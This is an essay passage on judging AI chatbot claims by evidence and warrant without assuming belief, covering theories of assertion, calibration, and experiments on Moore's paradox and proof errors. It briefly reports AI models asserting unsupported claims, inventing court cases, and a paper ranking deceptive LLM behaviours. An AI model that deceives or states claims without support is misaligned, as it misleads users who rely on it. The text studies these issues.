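# Judging what AI systems claim without assuming that they believe it

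## What does it mean to judge an AI's claim without saying that the AI believes it?

Functional epistemology is an approach to judging the text that AI systems produce. Readers who use it judge a claim by the evidence for it, the reliability of its source, and what they can do with it, without deciding whether the system believes it. The approach mostly concerns large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models answer in declarative sentences, which people use to state their beliefs. Philosophers disagree about whether the models have beliefs, and readers have to decide what to do with the answers in the meantime.

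Suppose a customer asks a chatbot when a package will arrive. The chatbot has no access to the carrier's tracking data, but it replies that the package will arrive on Thursday. Nothing in the customer's question or the model's other input establishes a delivery day, and general facts about how long parcels take would support a range of days at best. The claim therefore lacks adequate support, even if the package does come on Thursday. We can judge this without a theory of machine minds, because we are only assessing whether what went into the answer gave good reason to name that day.

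The example comes from DeVilling, who set out this version of functional epistemology in a 2025 preprint. DeVilling proposes judging an output (the text a system produces in reply to an input, considered apart from any state of the system) by its evidence, its source's reliability and its use, without making claims about mental states. DeVilling also proposes a standard called epistemic calibration, under which an output should state a claim with a force proportional to the support for it, so that users can adjust their trust to match. A flat "Thursday" fails this standard, while "Packages like this usually take three to five days, but I have no tracking data" would pass. DeVilling expresses the standard as a ratio of confidence to evidence, but offers the ratio as a guiding principle and not yet as a working measurement.

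The single-author preprint states a position without testing it in experiments, and it sometimes slips into mental language, such as a model's internal doubt. *A diagnostic hierarchy of epistemic betrayal in large language models* (Ryder, 2026) shares DeVilling's approach. It ranks deceptive behaviours by how deeply they damage the means of correcting errors, and describes them by function and reliability, without appeal to mental states or moral intent. This is a bolder use of the method than the package case, because people usually define deception by what the deceiver intends.

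### How a language model arrives at "Thursday"

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. After "To be or not to", for example, it might assign the highest probability to "be" (Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). A sampling procedure then picks a token, often with some randomness, and adds it to the sequence. The model runs again on the longer sequence, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on numerical weights, which developers set in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the weights to improve the model's predictions of the next token across a body of text that often contains trillions of words. In post-training, they adjust the weights further, using sample conversations and responses that people have ranked, to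 favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Many products add retrieval, in which software searches a database or the web and places what it finds in the model's input before the answer begins.

For the package, retrieval makes most of the difference. If the carrier's record was in the input, "Thursday" could have come from the record. If it was not, the day came from patterns that training left in the weights, including patterns in what replies about deliveries tend to look like. An inspector who finds out which of these happened has learned a great deal about the claim's support. (Not everything: an output can misreport a record that sits in the input.)

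None of this settles whether the system has beliefs. Even a system that only predicted tokens could make worthwhile claims. Given the tracking record, it could produce a well-supported delivery date. The problem with the chatbot's "Thursday" is the missing record, and a human clerk who named a day without looking anything up would deserve the same criticism. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a model cannot believe or reason because it only predicts tokens. That argument ignores post-training, and it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does.

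### Belief, knowledge and warrant

A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, and it is true or false. "The package will arrive on Thursday" and its German translation express the same proposition. A belief is the state of taking a proposition to be true. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) groups belief with desire and subjective probability as propositional attitudes, which are attitudes to propositions, such as the proposition that it is hot outside.

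People routinely use attitudes such as belief and desire to predict what others will do. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, Jay wants to avoid Sally and hears that she will be at tonight's party. You infer that he now believes she will be there, and you predict that he will stay away. So when you credit someone with a belief, you usually expect it to affect what else they say and do. According to the same entry, philosophers disagree about what these attitudes are, and a few doubt that they exist.

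Belief matters here because it sits inside the traditional account of knowledge. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* sets it out, a person S knows a proposition *p* if and only if:

1. *p* is true;
2. S believes that *p*;
3. S is justified in believing that *p*.

The justification condition is meant to exclude luck. William flips a coin and feels sure, for no reason, that it will land tails. It does, but he didn't know it would. Few epistemologists now think the three conditions are enough for knowledge. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara gave a counterexample around 770. Thirsty travellers see what looks like water and walk towards it. They find that it was a mirage, but there happens to be water under a rock at that spot. Their belief that there was water there was true and they had reason for it, yet it seems wrong to say they knew.

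Most epistemologists still regard each of the three conditions as necessary for knowledge. On that view, saying that the chatbot knows the delivery date implies that it believes something. Functional evaluation covers whether the chatbot's claim is true and supported, but not whether the chatbot believes it.

Justification is normally justification *for believing* something, so it may be hard to call a claim justified while setting belief aside. The same encyclopedia distinguishes propositional justification, which is having sufficient reason to believe a proposition, from doxastic justification, which is properly holding a belief one actually has. For example, Ingrid ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous, then decides that it is dangerous because a black cat crosses the street. She has good reason to believe this but believes it for a bad reason, so she has propositional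 justification without doxastic justification. Doxastic justification needs a belief to assess, so it is unavailable to anyone who has set belief aside. Propositional justification looks more promising because it can be present where nobody has formed the belief. But it still belongs to the person who has the reasons, and with a chatbot it is not obvious who that would be.

Warrant is the neutral word for the support that a claim has. It comes in degrees and is distinct from truth. The chatbot's answer of "Thursday" has very little warrant, even if the package arrives on Thursday morning.

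### Content and force

To assert is to claim that something is the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* contrasts "There is beer in the fridge" with "Is there a beer in the fridge?" and "Put a beer in the fridge!" All three concern beer in a fridge, but typically only someone who says the first is making an assertion. Philosophers call this a difference in force, as opposed to content. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce observed that the same proposition can be affirmed, doubted, or put as a question. The German logician Gottlob Frege noticed that a proposition can also occur inside an assertion without being asserted. For example, someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" has not asserted that it is raining.

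Assertoric force also varies in strength. "It will arrive on Thursday" has more force than "it should arrive around Thursday", and a line in a play has none. Assertion is often described as presenting something as true, but according to the encyclopedia, guesses and conjectures also do this in a way, so the description leaves much unexplained.

An experiment on Moore's paradox keeps a sentence's words the same and changes only whether the speaker asserts its first half or reads it aloud. G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, gave twelve language models similar sentences and asked whether the speaker, Robin, was making sense. In one version, Robin sincerely made the whole statement. In the other, a teacher had asked her to read a line from a worksheet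 and add a comment, so she read "The side gate is closed" and added "but I don't believe that." The share of "yes" answers was on average 53 percentage points higher in the reading version when the models reasoned before answering, and 40 points higher when they did not. For ordinary coherent sentences, the gains were 6 and 15 points respectively, so the classroom setting alone explains little of the effect.

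The models' answers thus depended on the act as well as the words. Zheng and colleagues doubt that the models reached these answers by thinking about Robin. They conclude from further tests and the models' written reasoning that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and were applying a remembered rule. This explains how the models produced their answers but doesn't make the answers any worse.

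Their explanation of the paradox is that asserting something means representing oneself as believing it or having grounds for it, so Robin's denial clashes with her statement. This explanation is harder to reconcile with functional evaluation, because if a chatbot has no beliefs, it is unclear whether its outputs are assertions or only look like them.

A more radical doubt is whether a chatbot's reply means anything at all. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only when the right kinds of intention lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If so, the chatbot's reply expresses no proposition, and there is nothing to test for support. Other philosophers answer that a model's words inherit their meaning from the human community whose text it learned from. Functional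 evaluation can probably survive even if they are wrong, with the small concession that it tests what a reader understood by the output, not what the output itself means. If the customer takes the reply to mean that the package will come on Thursday and makes plans, one can test that proposition.

### Four questions about one answer

People complain that a chatbot "thinks" the package is coming on Thursday, or that it sounded "so confident". Such complaints can mean several things, and it helps to ask separately:

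- Does the system believe that the package will arrive on Thursday?
- Does the output assert it?
- Is the output warranted?
- Is the system's confidence calibrated?

Even when people make claims, belief, assertion and warrant are distinct. A clerk who knows that a parcel is lost but says it will arrive on Thursday has asserted something he does not believe. A clerk who says the same thing on a hunch may believe it completely, but his claim has no more warrant than the first clerk's.

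Whether it makes sense to ask for warrant can depend on an output's force. Suppose the customer had asked the chatbot to translate a German sentence, and the output was "The package will arrive on Thursday." The words are the same as before, but it would be silly to ask for the tracking data behind them, because what needs checking is whether they translate the German correctly.

Calibration is a property of a set of answers, never of a single one. A confidence signal is any number that someone reads off a system or its output and treats as the chance that the answer is right. The signal is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. (This is the statistical sense. DeVilling's epistemic calibration compares wording with support.) Suppose a retailer's chatbot attaches 70% to each of a thousand delivery dates, and 700 of them are correct. Its signal is perfectly calibrated at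 the 70% level. But the model may have had no access to tracking records, in which case each date would rest on how parcels generally travel. That supports "probably Thursday" fairly well but a flat "Thursday" poorly.

The opposite mismatch is also possible. If the input contains accurate tracking records, 95% of the dates might be right while the system attaches a probability of 50% to each. The dates would then be well warranted, but the signal would be badly calibrated because it is far too low.

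### Denying belief and leaving it open

People loosely use "deflationary" for two attitudes to machine belief. Some hold that language models have no beliefs, while others take no position because their judgement of a claim does not depend on the answer. Functional evaluation requires only that we leave the question open.

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) defines deflationism as the view that no attributions of mental states to language models are accurate or appropriate, and inflationism as the view that at least some are. Deflationism is a substantial claim and needs an argument, which someone who merely leaves the question open does not have to give. The paper examines two common arguments for deflationism, that the models' humanlike performance breaks down too easily and that their causal history explains that performance away, and finds neither decisive.

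Some cautious remarks about language models also leave open whether the models have beliefs. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words such as "knows" and "believes" lead people to see these systems as more human-like than they are. Someone could follow this advice about vocabulary without deciding that the systems believe nothing. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the way language models handle knowledge differs sharply from human cognition. Even if they are right, it would take a further argument to show that the models have no beliefs.

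There are good reasons not to go to the opposite extreme and infer belief directly from confident prose. *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a 2026 paper on assessing consciousness in AI, points out that developers train language models to reproduce the patterns of human conversation. *From cacophony to hierarchy* contrasts this with an animal's signs of pain, which nobody supposes the animal learned by imitating creatures in pain. Imitation could instead explain anything a language model does that looks like a sign of belief.

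Some researchers want to talk about belief-like states while staying neutral on whether they are real beliefs. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, proposes that we can understand these systems as having quasi-beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the belief, whether or not it is a real belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether attributing beliefs to a model helps to predict its outputs. It reports that the attribution can be a useful abstraction, but acknowledges that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the model believes anything.

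Functional evaluation can assume less than either of these. Attributing even a quasi-belief to the system requires looking at its wider behavior, such as whether it gives the same date when the customer rephrases the question or acts on that date when it schedules a reminder. The verdict on "Thursday" required only the output and the facts about what information the model had, so an inflationist and a deflationist could both accept it.

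## Can a sentence be an assertion if its source has no beliefs?

Criticising a chatbot for saying "The package will arrive on Thursday" without evidence seems to assume that the chatbot claimed something. If making a claim requires beliefs, and the chatbot has none, then asking it for evidence could be as silly as asking a parrot.

Whether it is silly depends on what asserting is. Philosophers have defended several accounts of assertion, which differ on whether the chatbot's answer counts as an assertion. Suppose that the chatbot has no beliefs.

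### Expressing a belief

According to a view that goes back at least to Kant, to assert something is to express one's belief in it. Lies are a problem for this view, because a clerk who knows a parcel is lost but says it will arrive on Thursday doesn't believe what he says. The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave an account that includes lies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a speaker who asserts something either directly expresses a belief or intends the listener to think he has one.

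A chatbot without beliefs has none to express. To assert as the liar does, it would need an intention about what the customer will think of it, and it is hard to see how something with no beliefs could have such an intention. Bernard Williams's account therefore excludes the chatbot, a conclusion he had drawn about machines as early as 1973. For him, the concept of assertion involves "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe". Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, reconstructs his reasoning: an agent can assert sincerely only if it could have chosen to assert insincerely, and a machine has no will with which to choose.

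This requires the speaker to be the kind of thing that has beliefs and can speak in line with them or against them, though it doesn't have to believe the particular thing it says.

Max Black and Donald Davidson proposed the weaker condition that a speaker who asserts a proposition represents herself as believing it. A chatbot might meet this condition without having beliefs, since a speaker can represent herself as believing something she doesn't. But the encyclopedia notes that it is hard to say what "represents" means here. An actor who says "I'm in the biology department" on stage also represents himself, in a sense, as believing it, yet he isn't asserting anything. The chatbot's wording gives the customer the same signs of belief as a clerk's would, but whether it represents belief in more than the actor's sense is roughly the question we started with.

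### Intending to be believed

Paul Grice analysed what a speaker means in terms of what the speaker intends, and his analysis converts easily into a definition of assertion. A speaker S asserts *p* by an utterance if and only if there is a hearer H such that:

1. S intends the utterance to make H believe *p*;
2. S intends H to recognise this intention;
3. S intends H to believe *p* at least partly because of it.

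The last condition separates telling people something from letting them find it out. A clerk who leaves the tracking page open on the counter may want the customer to read the date, and may not mind if she notices that he wants this. But he expects her to believe the date because the carrier's record shows it. If he tells her "Thursday", he expects her to believe it partly because she can see that he wants her to.

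The definition doesn't mention what S believes, and a liar can meet all three conditions. It excludes the chatbot because it requires S to have intentions about what another person will recognise and why she will change her mind. Something without beliefs presumably has no view of other people's minds.

The usual objection is that Grice asks too much. Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, mentions a two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie. The child communicates perfectly well, and nobody supposes that she intends her father to recognise her intention and respond partly for that reason. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, add that the requirement may be too strong even for ordinary adult conversation, in which people often get by on cruder guesses about each other. (This is Iwan Williams, not Bernard.)

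Some critics argue that language models, lacking communicative intentions, don't participate in language. Leighton concludes that these critics have assumed Grice's theory in their premise. People can still take up, challenge and correct the models' outputs. That seems right about language in general, but it doesn't show that the models make assertions. The two-year-old who asks for a cookie is making a request, and one could give up Grice's conditions for requests while keeping them for assertions. Leighton allows that the models may not be speakers in Grice's full sense, and distinguishes responding to the norms of a practice, which the models do, from owning one's claims as commitments, which they don't.

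The retailer does have intentions. It presumably wants customers to believe what its chatbot tells them, though nobody at the company intended this customer to believe "Thursday". Whether that makes the answer the retailer's own assertion, made by proxy, is a question about responsibility, which the next section discusses.

### Being subject to a norm

In the 1990s, Timothy Williamson proposed instead that assertion is the speech act with a particular rule, of the form "assert *p* only if *p* has property C". Philosophers have since argued mostly about what C is.

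| Norm | Assert *p* only if | Could a source without beliefs comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | you know *p* | Not if knowledge requires belief |
| Truth | *p* is true | Yes, whenever the package does come on Thursday |
| Belief | you believe *p* | Never |
| Justification | you are justified in believing *p* | Perhaps, if it can have good reason for a belief it doesn't hold |

On Williamson's approach, an assertion that breaks the norm is still an assertion, just as a driver who breaks the speed limit is still driving. It counts as an assertion because the norm applies to it. So even the belief norm does not rule out assertions by the chatbot. It implies only that any assertion the chatbot makes breaks the norm, even when the chatbot copies the right date from the carrier's record.

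Williamson himself thinks the norm is knowledge. When someone says the package will arrive on Thursday, "How do you know?" is a natural challenge. He also argues that if you hold one ticket in a very large lottery and I tell you "Your ticket did not win" purely because of the odds, I have done something wrong, even though what I said is overwhelmingly likely to be true. The chatbot's answer can have the same fault. Even if 95% of such parcels arrived on a Thursday, a customer who was told "Thursday" without qualification would be annoyed to learn that the chatbot had based its answer only on that statistic.

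Critics reply that the knowledge norm rules out too many assertions. Suppose you look at a café clock and tell a friend that it is 4:35. The clock stopped days ago, but by luck it is 4:35. You didn't know the time, but your answer seems proper. Williamson can say that you broke the rule reasonably and so deserve no blame. His critics answer that if being reasonable is enough to make an assertion proper, it should be part of the norm. Another criticism is that assertion needs no special norm. Perhaps people who assert things represent themselves as knowing them, so asserting something without knowing it breaks the ordinary moral rule against misleading others.

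A counterexample from Jennifer Lackey bears more directly on machines. Stella, a schoolteacher, is a creationist but knows that the evidence favours evolution, so she tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe this, but as a teacher she seems right to say it. Lackey thinks such cases support a justification norm, which requires only that it be reasonable to believe what one says. Defenders of the knowledge norm have tried to reconcile the case with their view.

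If Lackey is right, a speaker can properly assert something based on the evidence, without relying on her own opinion. That is roughly what we would want from a delivery chatbot. But Stella has plenty of other beliefs, including beliefs about what the evidence supports and what her job requires. Her case shows that a speaker can assert something she doesn't believe, but it leaves open whether a source with no beliefs at all can assert anything.

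Norm accounts must also explain what makes a norm apply to the chatbot. Nobody can play chess unless the rules of chess are in force, and the same presumably goes for assertion. If a speaker has to understand the norm or commit to it, then assertion again requires mental states. Other answers depend on the commitments a speaker takes on or, as in Butlin and Viebahn's *AI Assertion*, on whether other people can sanction the speaker. These answers also belong with the question of responsibility. Norm accounts therefore leave open whether a chatbot can assert, whereas the accounts of Bernard Williams and Grice imply that it can't.

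### Moore's paradox

The best evidence that assertion is tied to belief is Moore's paradox, the absurdity of saying "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." I can sensibly say that it is raining and *you* don't believe it, or that it rained yesterday and I didn't believe it at the time. The absurdity arises only when I deny my own current belief in what I'm asserting, so asserting seems to involve belief in some way.

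Most of the accounts can explain this. If asserting expresses belief, the speaker expresses a belief and denies having it. The knowledge norm requires her to know that it is raining, which involves believing it, and also to know that she doesn't believe it, but she can't know both. The belief norm gives a similar result.

The justification norm is different, because a person can have good grounds for both halves. Suppose Robin has read the inspection reports on a glass skywalk and watched people cross it safely, but steps back because she still expects the glass to give way. "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is" fairly summarizes her situation, and she may say it under the justification norm but not under the belief norm.

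In an experiment published in October 2026, Zheng and colleagues used cases like this to find out which norm language models apply. They tested eleven open-weight models from the Qwen, K2 and Gemma families, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, each with reasoning on and off. They turned each of 200 everyday propositions into a Moorean sentence ("The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that"), an ordinary sentence ending "but that's okay" and a contradiction ending "but it isn't". Overall, the models accepted the ordinary sentences most often, the contradictions least often and the Moorean sentences somewhere in between, as people do in the same task, though Haiku with reasoning on did not follow this pattern. The models accepted paraphrases of the Moorean sentences no more often than the originals in any family, so they were not just reacting to a familiar string of words.

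Zheng and colleagues also ran a check on the classroom version, in which Robin reads the first half of the sentence from a worksheet. In the check, Robin says "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" in the same classroom. Nobody gave her the words "It's my turn" to read, so she asserts them. Acceptance of this sentence fell by 4 percentage points with reasoning and rose by 10 without, far smaller changes than for the sentence she read aloud.

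Zheng and colleagues then put each model in two roles. They described twelve situations that differed in the facts, Robin's evidence, her beliefs and what she was doing, such as asserting, reading aloud or teasing a friend. In the role of speaker, the model rated how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences: *p*, not *p*, "I don't know whether *p*", and the Moorean sentence. In the role of listener, it heard one of these sentences and rated how likely each situation was. If a listener reasons about the speaker, the ratings should fit together like this:

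$$L(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\,S(u \mid s)$$

Here $L(s \mid u)$ is the probability the listener gives to situation *s* after hearing utterance *u*, $P(s)$ is the probability of that situation beforehand, and $S(u \mid s)$ is the probability that a speaker in that situation would say *u*. If a speaker would never say *u* in some situation, $S(u \mid s)$ is zero and the listener should rule that situation out, however common it is.

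As speakers, most of the models followed the belief norm. In the skywalk case, they predicted that Robin would say the skywalk is *not* safe, which matches her belief but contradicts her evidence. The Qwen and Gemma models and Haiku fit the belief norm better than the justification norm, and reasoning increased the difference. The K2 models with reasoning fit both norms equally well.

As listeners, the same models often accepted situations in which, as speakers, they would never have Robin say the Moorean sentence. With reasoning on, they treated 27% to 58% of these situations as possible explanations of the sentence, depending on the model family. Without reasoning, the range was 2% to 34%, so reasoning made the mismatch worse. Many of the Qwen and Gemma models, and Haiku, ruled out the sentence for Robin at the skywalk but, as listeners, judged the skywalk a likely setting for it. Only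 4 of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning mode were consistent across all twelve situations.

The written reasoning fits this picture. In 1,741 reasoning traces, Zheng and colleagues found no chain of steps that went from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could properly assert. Haiku cited a rule about assertion or the paradox in every one of its skywalk traces, and in about half of them it rejected the sentence on that basis, although the story makes sense of it. (Written reasoning may not reflect how a model actually reaches an answer, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge.)

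The prompts describe what Robin believes, and the experiment tests how models judge what Robin says. It doesn't test whether the models themselves have beliefs. A system without beliefs could still learn from human writing that people connect assertion with belief, and then apply that connection inconsistently.

A Moorean sentence from the chatbot itself is a more telling test. If it told a customer, "The package will arrive on Thursday, but I'm a language model and don't believe anything," the reply would be odd, but she could treat the second half as a disclaimer about machines and still rely on the date. The reply "The package will arrive on Thursday, but I have no grounds whatsoever for saying so" would be useless to her. If most people would react this way, which is a guess, they already hold chatbots to something closer to a justification norm than a belief norm.

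### Could a chatbot have beliefs and still not assert?

In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) allows that language models may have beliefs and other attitudes but argues that they still cannot make assertions. He reserves "assertion" for speech whose purpose is to pass on knowledge directly, as part of a shared inquiry, by giving one's word.

His key notion is discursive respect. You have it for the person you are talking to if you are disposed to give proper weight to what they want from the conversation, and to speak accordingly. If they have asked a question, this usually means trying to give them a relevant, informative and true answer. The argument runs as follows:

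1. To be a cooperative speaker, one must have discursive respect.
2. Present-day language models cannot have discursive respect.
3. So they cannot be cooperative speakers.
4. To assert, one must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that fully successful assertions do.
5. That ability depends on being able to speak cooperatively.
6. So present-day language models cannot assert.

The argument doesn't exclude liars, because it requires an ability that liars can have. The lying clerk could have helped the customer, and he deceives her by seeming to help.

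Almotahari defends the second premise by appealing to what we owe the people we talk to. If you walk away while someone is mid-sentence, you owe them an apology or an explanation. He argues that anyone who benefits from a partner's respect in a cooperative project ought to return it, because otherwise they are freeloading. If a chatbot had discursive respect for you, you would therefore owe it some in return. But you can close its tab halfway through an answer and owe it nothing, so he concludes that it has no such respect. He suggests that this may be because nothing we say can make a chatbot feel small or harm it in the way that disrespect harms people.

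The weak point is the step from "we owe it nothing" to "it has no such disposition". Suppose a system reliably worked out what each customer needed to know and answered accordingly, but nothing could harm it. We might owe it nothing for that reason, but it would still be disposed to serve the customer's purpose, and that disposition seems to be the part that helps pass on knowledge. Almotahari would answer that this isn't discursive respect, because discursive respect requires being owed respect in return. That answer is consistent, but it makes the second premise true by requiring a moral standing that seems to have little to do with how a customer learns a delivery date.

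He also cites the models' tendency to make things up and the claim that they are trained to continue text plausibly without regard to truth. This is weaker support because it leaves out post-training.

Almotahari considers a reply that people more enthusiastic about language models could give. They could grant that assertion, strictly speaking, involves belief and decision, but say that chatbots make "quasi-assertions", which, when all goes well, convey information in fundamentally the same way. He quotes Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, who ask why an announcement over an airport loudspeaker should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does. Passengers hear the same message and seem to learn the new gate in the same way.

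Almotahari replies that if quasi-assertion needs cooperation to pass on knowledge, his argument applies to it unchanged. If it doesn't, it is a different way of passing on knowledge from the one that people use at their best. He also thinks a model couldn't have "quasi-respect" to go with its quasi-assertions, because anything similar enough to respect to serve the same purpose would also oblige us to return it.

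He says that the airport computer is not cooperating with the passengers but the employee is, unless the employee is mindlessly performing a robotic task. This exception is awkward for him because many airport announcements probably do come from bored people reading from a screen, and passengers still find their gates.

Almotahari's fifth premise concerns only how conversations *ought* to work. It doesn't mean that knowledge passes only between cooperative speakers, which would be false. Suppose a clerk doesn't care about customers but is afraid of his supervisor, so he always reads the correct date from the record. A customer who knows about the supervisor can learn the date from him. Almotahari agrees about such cases and allows that they may be common. He says that discovering a speaker's indifference would undermine your reason to believe them unless you had independent evidence of their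 reliability, and he compares what we learn from language models to what we learn from reliable clocks or macaques' signals.

The premise is plausible on that reading, but it supports only the much more modest conclusion that the chatbot cannot give its word as a good friend can. The chatbot may still make assertions in the everyday sense, which Almotahari doesn't object to, and his argument doesn't rule out that customers learn from it. A later section discusses how they could learn from a source that has no beliefs.

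### Between yes and no

Mallory, by contrast, accepts that the outputs of present chatbots, at least, are literally meaningless, and asks why people aren't confused when they talk to one. Mallory's answer is that they are playing a game of make-believe. When children decide that the floor is lava, the carpet becomes a prop that determines what they should imagine. In the same way, the text on the screen is a prop, and the customer who reads it should imagine that a helpful character has said her package will arrive on Thursday.

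Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, an early chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist, and was alarmed when his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. He thought the program had caused delusional thinking. Mallory thinks she was no more deluded than someone who cries at the theatre, and that it is understandable she didn't want a colleague watching.

Make-believe can also teach us about the real world. If I tell you that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, you imagine a boot and learn where to look on the map. Mallory thinks we use pocket calculators in the same way. The display shows only marks, but we treat them as answers, and this works because they reliably match the correct sums. A Ouija board's messages don't reliably match the facts, so playing the same kind of game with one teaches us nothing. The delivery chatbot is like the calculator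 when its input includes the tracking record, and closer to the Ouija board when it doesn't.

Fictionalism is enough for functional evaluation, since an evaluator can check the imagined claim for truth and support like any other. It is less convincing as a description of users. Someone who rearranges her Thursday around a delivery doesn't seem to be pretending. Mallory concedes that some people are mistaken, such as those who argue with social media bots they believe are human. Williams and Bayne object that fictionalism treats a chatbot as just a better prop than a calculator, when it is really closer to being a speaker.

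Williams and Bayne view chatbots as *proto-asserters*, like toddlers. A toddler who is asked what she did today may say "Zoo!" It would be odd to say either that she has asserted that she went to the zoo or that she has done nothing of the kind. She only partly understands her words and has a limited grasp of other minds, and we correct her without holding her fully responsible. Williams and Bayne compare her to a child who has taken a few wobbly steps but isn't quite walking yet.

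Williams and Bayne argue that chatbots also have some features of asserters, though a different mix. Chatbots can defend a statement when a user challenges it, explain it, and withdraw it when it turns out to be wrong. They may also have states somewhat like beliefs. In some models, researchers have found patterns of internal activity that track whether an input statement is true, and were able to make the model treat false statements as true by altering these patterns. Williams and Bayne considered the models' ability to reason about other minds brittle at best, but their evidence dates from 2024 or earlier, and chatbots' mix of features may well have changed since.

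Mitchell Green and Jan Michel hold that acts such as promising, betting and asserting do not come in degrees, so nothing can partly assert. The category of proto-asserter may also be too broad. A thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough complaints responds to correction, but nobody wants to call it a proto-asserter. Williams and Bayne reply that it has hardly any of the other features, and that we would become less reluctant if we kept adding them. This is persuasive about the thermometer, but it also means that we don't learn much from calling the chatbot a proto-asserter until someone says which features it has.

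In the research talk *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, Marsili proposes that outputs satisfy different conceptions of assertoric force to different degrees, which would explain why people feel both that language models assert and that they don't. Williams and Bayne, by contrast, consider only one capacity, which a chatbot has in part. On Marsili's view, we don't have to choose a single account of assertion. "The package will arrive on Thursday" could largely qualify as an assertion if asserting means presenting something as a fact, but barely qualify if it means expressing a belief.

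Presenting the date as a fact is the part that matters to someone who wants to know whether it has any support. Williams and Bayne point out that people who complain about hallucinations already rely on this. They object when a chatbot invents a court case in answer to a legal question, but not when it invents one for a short story. They can tell the two apart from the request and the wording, without knowing whether the chatbot believes anything. A parrot that squawks "Thursday" isn't answering a question, so it makes no sense to ask for the tracking record behind it.

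## Who answers for a claim that a machine produces?

Suppose the customer stays home all Thursday and the package doesn't come. She can complain to the chatbot, which will probably apologise, or to the retailer, which might refund her delivery charge. Her choice is philosophically interesting because, according to commitment accounts of assertion, to assert something is to become answerable for it.

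C. S. Peirce compared asserting to signing a contract, since someone who asserts a falsehood becomes liable to "the penalties of the social law" unless they have a good excuse. The philosopher Robert Brandom extended the speaker's responsibility to a claim's consequences. On his account, a speaker who asserts something takes on a responsibility to justify it and gives listeners permission to reason from it. A clerk who says a package will arrive on Thursday has also committed himself to its not arriving on Wednesday, so the customer may go out that day.

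These accounts seem to suit functional evaluation because they replace an inner state with a public status. People can be answerable for something without thinking about it, just as they can owe money without thinking about it. A clerk who says "Thursday" is equally answerable for that claim whether lying or honest.

Marsili, in *The definition of assertion* (2024), divides a speaker's commitment into two parts:

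- **Accountability:** other people may criticise or penalise the speaker if the claim is false. The usual penalty is a worse reputation as a source of information.
- **Discursive responsibility:** the speaker must respond to fair challenges to the claim's truth, by giving reasons, by pointing to someone whose word they relied on, or by withdrawing the claim.

Having to defend a claim and being open to blame if it is false can occur separately. Suppose a man at a work dinner says of two absent colleagues, "I bet they're in bed together", although he never invited one of them and left the other at the office with his paperwork. Nobody can demand that he prove it, because it was only a guess, but they can blame him when they find out what he knew. In a debating competition, a speaker must defend her side, but nobody blames her if it is false.

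Marsili's definition requires both. A speaker S asserts *p* if and only if:

1. S utters an expression with the content *p*;
2. S thereby presents *p* as true;
3. S thereby becomes accountable and discursively responsible for *p*.

The second condition answers an objection from the philosopher Peter Pagin. Someone who announces "I hereby commit myself to the proposition that Socrates never existed" accepts the responsibilities, but doesn't seem to have claimed that Socrates never existed.

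"The package will arrive on Thursday" appears to meet the first two conditions, at least if a chatbot's words mean anything. It is harder to tell whether it meets the third. Marsili discusses a person who accidentally produces a meaningful sentence in a foreign language, and says that one could exclude this case by requiring speakers to take on the commitment knowingly and intentionally. He takes no position on whether to add this requirement. Adding it would also exclude a chatbot without beliefs, since such a chatbot presumably does nothing knowingly.

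### Standing by a claim and what it implies

A chatbot can often do what discursive responsibility requires. If the customer asks how it knows, it can cite the tracking record or admit that it has none. But on Brandom's account, it should also stand by whatever follows from its claims. Poibeau draws on this tradition in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* to argue that a model's words can refer to things in the world even when what it says about them is false or unstable.

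Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, measured one kind of instability. They gave language models 300 problems in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", and asked for proofs. Each inference in a proof consists of a formula and up to five others from which it is supposed to follow. A program checks whether it does.

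One proof by GPT-5.2 derived "A16 or A15" and then concluded A15. This is like being told that a package will come on Thursday or Friday and concluding that it will come on Friday. When Arkoudas and Batzoglou separately asked GPT-5.2 whether the step was valid, its answer was no, with the obvious counterexample in which A16 is true and A15 is false.

They repeated this test with nine leading models. From each proof with a logical error, they picked one faulty step and asked the model that had written it whether the conclusion followed. The models rejected all 928 of these steps. They also rated the errors as easy to spot, with averages between 1.15 and 1.74 on a scale from 1 (trivial) to 5 (very hard).

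Arkoudas and Batzoglou turn these results into an epistemic stability index:

$$\text{ESI} = 1 - \frac{\log(1 + \gamma r)}{\log(1 + \gamma)}$$

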